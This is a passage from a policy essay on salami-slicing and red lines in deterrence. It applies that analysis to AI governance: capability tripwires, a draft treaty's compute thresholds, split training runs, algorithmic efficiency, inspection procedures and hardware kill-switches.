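If a defender's only available response is too large, it can prepare smaller ones. Maass suggests non-military penalties, cyber operations and matching moves elsewhere, all of which the defender should make known beforehand. Colas proposes "broadening the quarrel" and gives the speculative example of cutting Chinese student visas in response to expansion in the South China Sea. Preparing responses in advance also saves time. In August 1961 the Western governments needed eight days to agree on a trade-fair boycott and a partial ban on travel papers.

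Penalties of this kind often fall on people who had nothing to do with the offence, such as students. If the penalties are published in advance, a challenger can weigh them against the gain and may decide to accept them, as Putin apparently did over Crimea. The challenger can also take steps too small to trigger even the smallest penalty on the list.

### Adding up the steps

An article published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes windows broken in the Romanian hamlet of Plauru when Russia struck a Ukrainian port across the Danube, Russian flights into Danish and Estonian airspace, and Belarusian helicopters over Poland. Together these incidents look like a pattern, but a government can dismiss any one of them as an accident, and shooting down a helicopter that strayed briefly would look disproportionate.

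A defender can resist slicing by tying its threshold to the running total of its losses. In the ten-slice example, the defender loses 5 by responding and stops all later slices. If it announces that it will respond once its losses reach 3, whatever the size of the steps, the challenger gains nothing by cutting thinner slices. The threat is believable because at the third slice the defender can still save 8, more than the 5 it loses by responding. A trigger of 7 would not be believable, because only 4 would be left to save, so the trigger has to come while the total still looks small.

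The defender must also choose a period to count over. If the count resets each year, the challenger can take just under 3 a year and have everything in the fourth year. If it never resets, accidents alone could cross the threshold, since two aircraft a year straying by mistake would reach a limit of ten in five years. Allies would also have to agree on how to weigh different incidents, such as how many broken windows equal one intrusion by a fighter.

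Iran's 300-kilogram limit applied to a running total, because every gram of uranium that Iran enriched and kept counted towards it. Taiwan's defence ministry carefully counts Chinese flights, but it has not said that any total would bring a response.

### Penalties that start automatically

An automatic penalty would spare the defender from deciding, each time, whether a small breach is worth punishing. The sanctions clause in the Iran nuclear deal was partly automatic, because a Russian or Chinese veto could not stop the old UN sanctions from returning.

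But one of the parties still had to start the process, and for years the Europeans held back from a response that would restore every sanction at once. They invoked the clause in August 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed the plants, and the sanctions returned in September.

A better clause might have suspended one piece of sanctions relief for every 50 kilograms over the limit, without requiring a complaint or a vote, so that the penalty grew with the stockpile. But such a rule can't allow for a measuring error or a change of government, and the state bound by the limit could still stop just short of each 50-kilogram mark.

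### Taking slices in return

The CEPA article recommends that a defender "cut bits off the other side's sausages" instead of fighting over a particular incident. For example, the chairs of the three Baltic parliaments' foreign affairs committees could visit Taiwan together. Altman suggests that if China seized only the largest of the Senkakus, Japan could occupy the smaller ones. This would give Japan an option besides attacking or protesting, and China would have to decide whether to start a fight.

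Some of these slices do the other side little harm. Poland now calls the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad by its historic Polish name, Królewiec, which Moscow can ignore. Others apply more pressure, as when Lithuania tried to restrict the transit of sanctioned goods to Kaliningrad, though it then backed down. A defender that takes slices also weakens its own complaint about slicing, as Vietnam has done by building islands. Maass notes that the United States has little interest in the tit-for-tat conquests that past empires used to offset their rivals' gains.

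### Precise and ambiguous lines

If a line is precise, the challenger knows how far it can go, as North Korea did when Trump dismissed its short-range missiles. If the line is ambiguous, the challenger has to guess, but it can improve its guess by probing.

In an example with invented numbers, two states dispute something worth 10. The defender will respond at some point in the challenger's advance. The response reverses the challenger's latest step, and the challenger loses another 4 while the defender loses 5. The defender can announce that the point at which it will respond is 5, or keep it secret, in which case the challenger thinks it could be anywhere from 0 to 10.

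| Line | Challenger's best plan | Chance of a clash | Defender's average loss of the stake | Average loss including the cost of responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced at 5 | Take 5 and stop | None | 5 | 5 |
| Secret, challenger makes one leap | Leap to 3 | 30 percent | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Secret, challenger takes tiny steps | Continue until it has 6 | 60 percent | 4.2 | 7.2 |

Keeping the threshold's location secret works well against a challenger that makes one large move, because a wrong guess loses it everything it tried to take. A challenger that takes tiny steps risks only the latest step and the penalty, so it goes further and a clash is twice as likely. The power-grid example that Hendrycks and Khoja use to defend ambiguity concerns a sudden attack, which is the case where ambiguity works best.

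The announced line works here only because the challenger believes it. JINSA's *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), which argues for military pressure on Iran, recommends a "firm but not overly precise red line", but only alongside a record of using force. A defender without such a record gains little from vagueness, since its rival may conclude that there is no line at all. One sensible approach is to be exact about what will bring a small response and vague about what would bring a large one.

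### A limit on AI training

For AI, one option is to define thresholds by what models can do. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" for an ability that obliges a developer to have certain safeguards in place, and to delay if it does not. One of his examples is the ability to guide a non-expert in making a chemical or biological weapon. Vague wording does little harm while models fail even easy tests, but it leaves much room for interpretation once they pass. He therefore wants each tripwire to come with a "limit eval", the hardest test that is practical to run, such as guiding an amateur through a safe task of the same difficulty. If a model does well on it, the developer should assume that the model may have the dangerous ability. Such tests are expensive and can be run only after the model is built.

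Scher and colleagues at MIRI would also prefer to limit AI systems' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. Their draft treaty therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.

The ban's threshold is below the scale of training that developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. There is no natural break at that level. The paper sets the limit low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and it cites the Washington Naval Treaty, which also set limits that forced states to scrap ships they already had.

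The draft also contains a kind of tripwire. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval before a run above 10^22 starts. If a developer at a declared site started such a run without their signatures, nobody could mistake it for a small change in an existing practice.

### Split runs and better algorithms

A developer could try to stay under the limits by dividing its work among many places. The draft requires governments to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) into declared, monitored facilities. Owners may keep smaller sets elsewhere but may not link or move them to avoid monitoring. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that if developers can pool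 small clusters, inspectors will have to watch those too. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that the draft's cluster limit alone would not stop split runs, and also recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and limits on memory.

The draft also covers work divided among countries. If a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, the draft holds all three governments responsible. It is less clear about work divided over time. Models that predate the treaty may receive further training of up to 10^23 operations, but the draft sets this limit for each run and does not specify whether several runs on one model count together. A limit on each model's total further training would settle this.

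Better algorithms weaken a compute limit even if no one crosses it. Each year, the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has been falling to about a third of the previous year's figure. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what had required 27 times as many at the start. To hold ability constant, the treaty's members would have to cut the ban's threshold to a third of its level every year. After four years it would stand at about 1.2 × 10^22, close to the level where monitoring begins. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that compute limits need continual adjustment, and cites a warning that simply lowering them would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

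Scher and colleagues propose letting the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The body would also test new models to find out how capable a given number of operations can make them. Above 10^22 operations, developers could use only approved techniques.

The draft also restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. The authors admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop the steady gains. Inspectors can count operations, but someone has to judge whether a piece of research is a material advance, and researchers could approach that line gradually. The precise limit on computation therefore depends on a vague limit on research. Interviews and auditors inside high-risk organisations might reveal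 a large project, but a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

### What enforcement would require

Governments would first have to find the chips. The draft gives them 120 days to locate and declare every cluster above the limit. Sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, but those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find.

The procedure is much faster than the year that a government might otherwise need. A government accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and it must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. Penalties start with extra monitoring and rise to surrendering chips, then sanctions, and as a last resort sabotage or military attack on AI hardware. The parties would promise in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack, but a nuclear power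 seems unlikely to keep that promise while a rival is bombing its data centres.

The decision to inspect is a weak point because it belongs to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. Either country could therefore block a surprise inspection of its own sites, which recreates the veto that the Iran deal avoided. A government that suspected cheating would still have its own intelligence and its inspectors at the declared sites, but the stronger penalties it could use without the other's consent would mostly be sanctions or an attack.

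One proposed option is closer to an automatic penalty. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences, or each superpower could hold a switch that permanently shuts down the other's clusters. A state could then halt a rival's training without bombing anything. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that most of the mechanisms best suited to verifying a treaty still need research or are speculative, and Scher and colleagues expect secure versions of such controls to take two to five years. A government would also be giving its main rival the power to switch off its AI industry in a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan.
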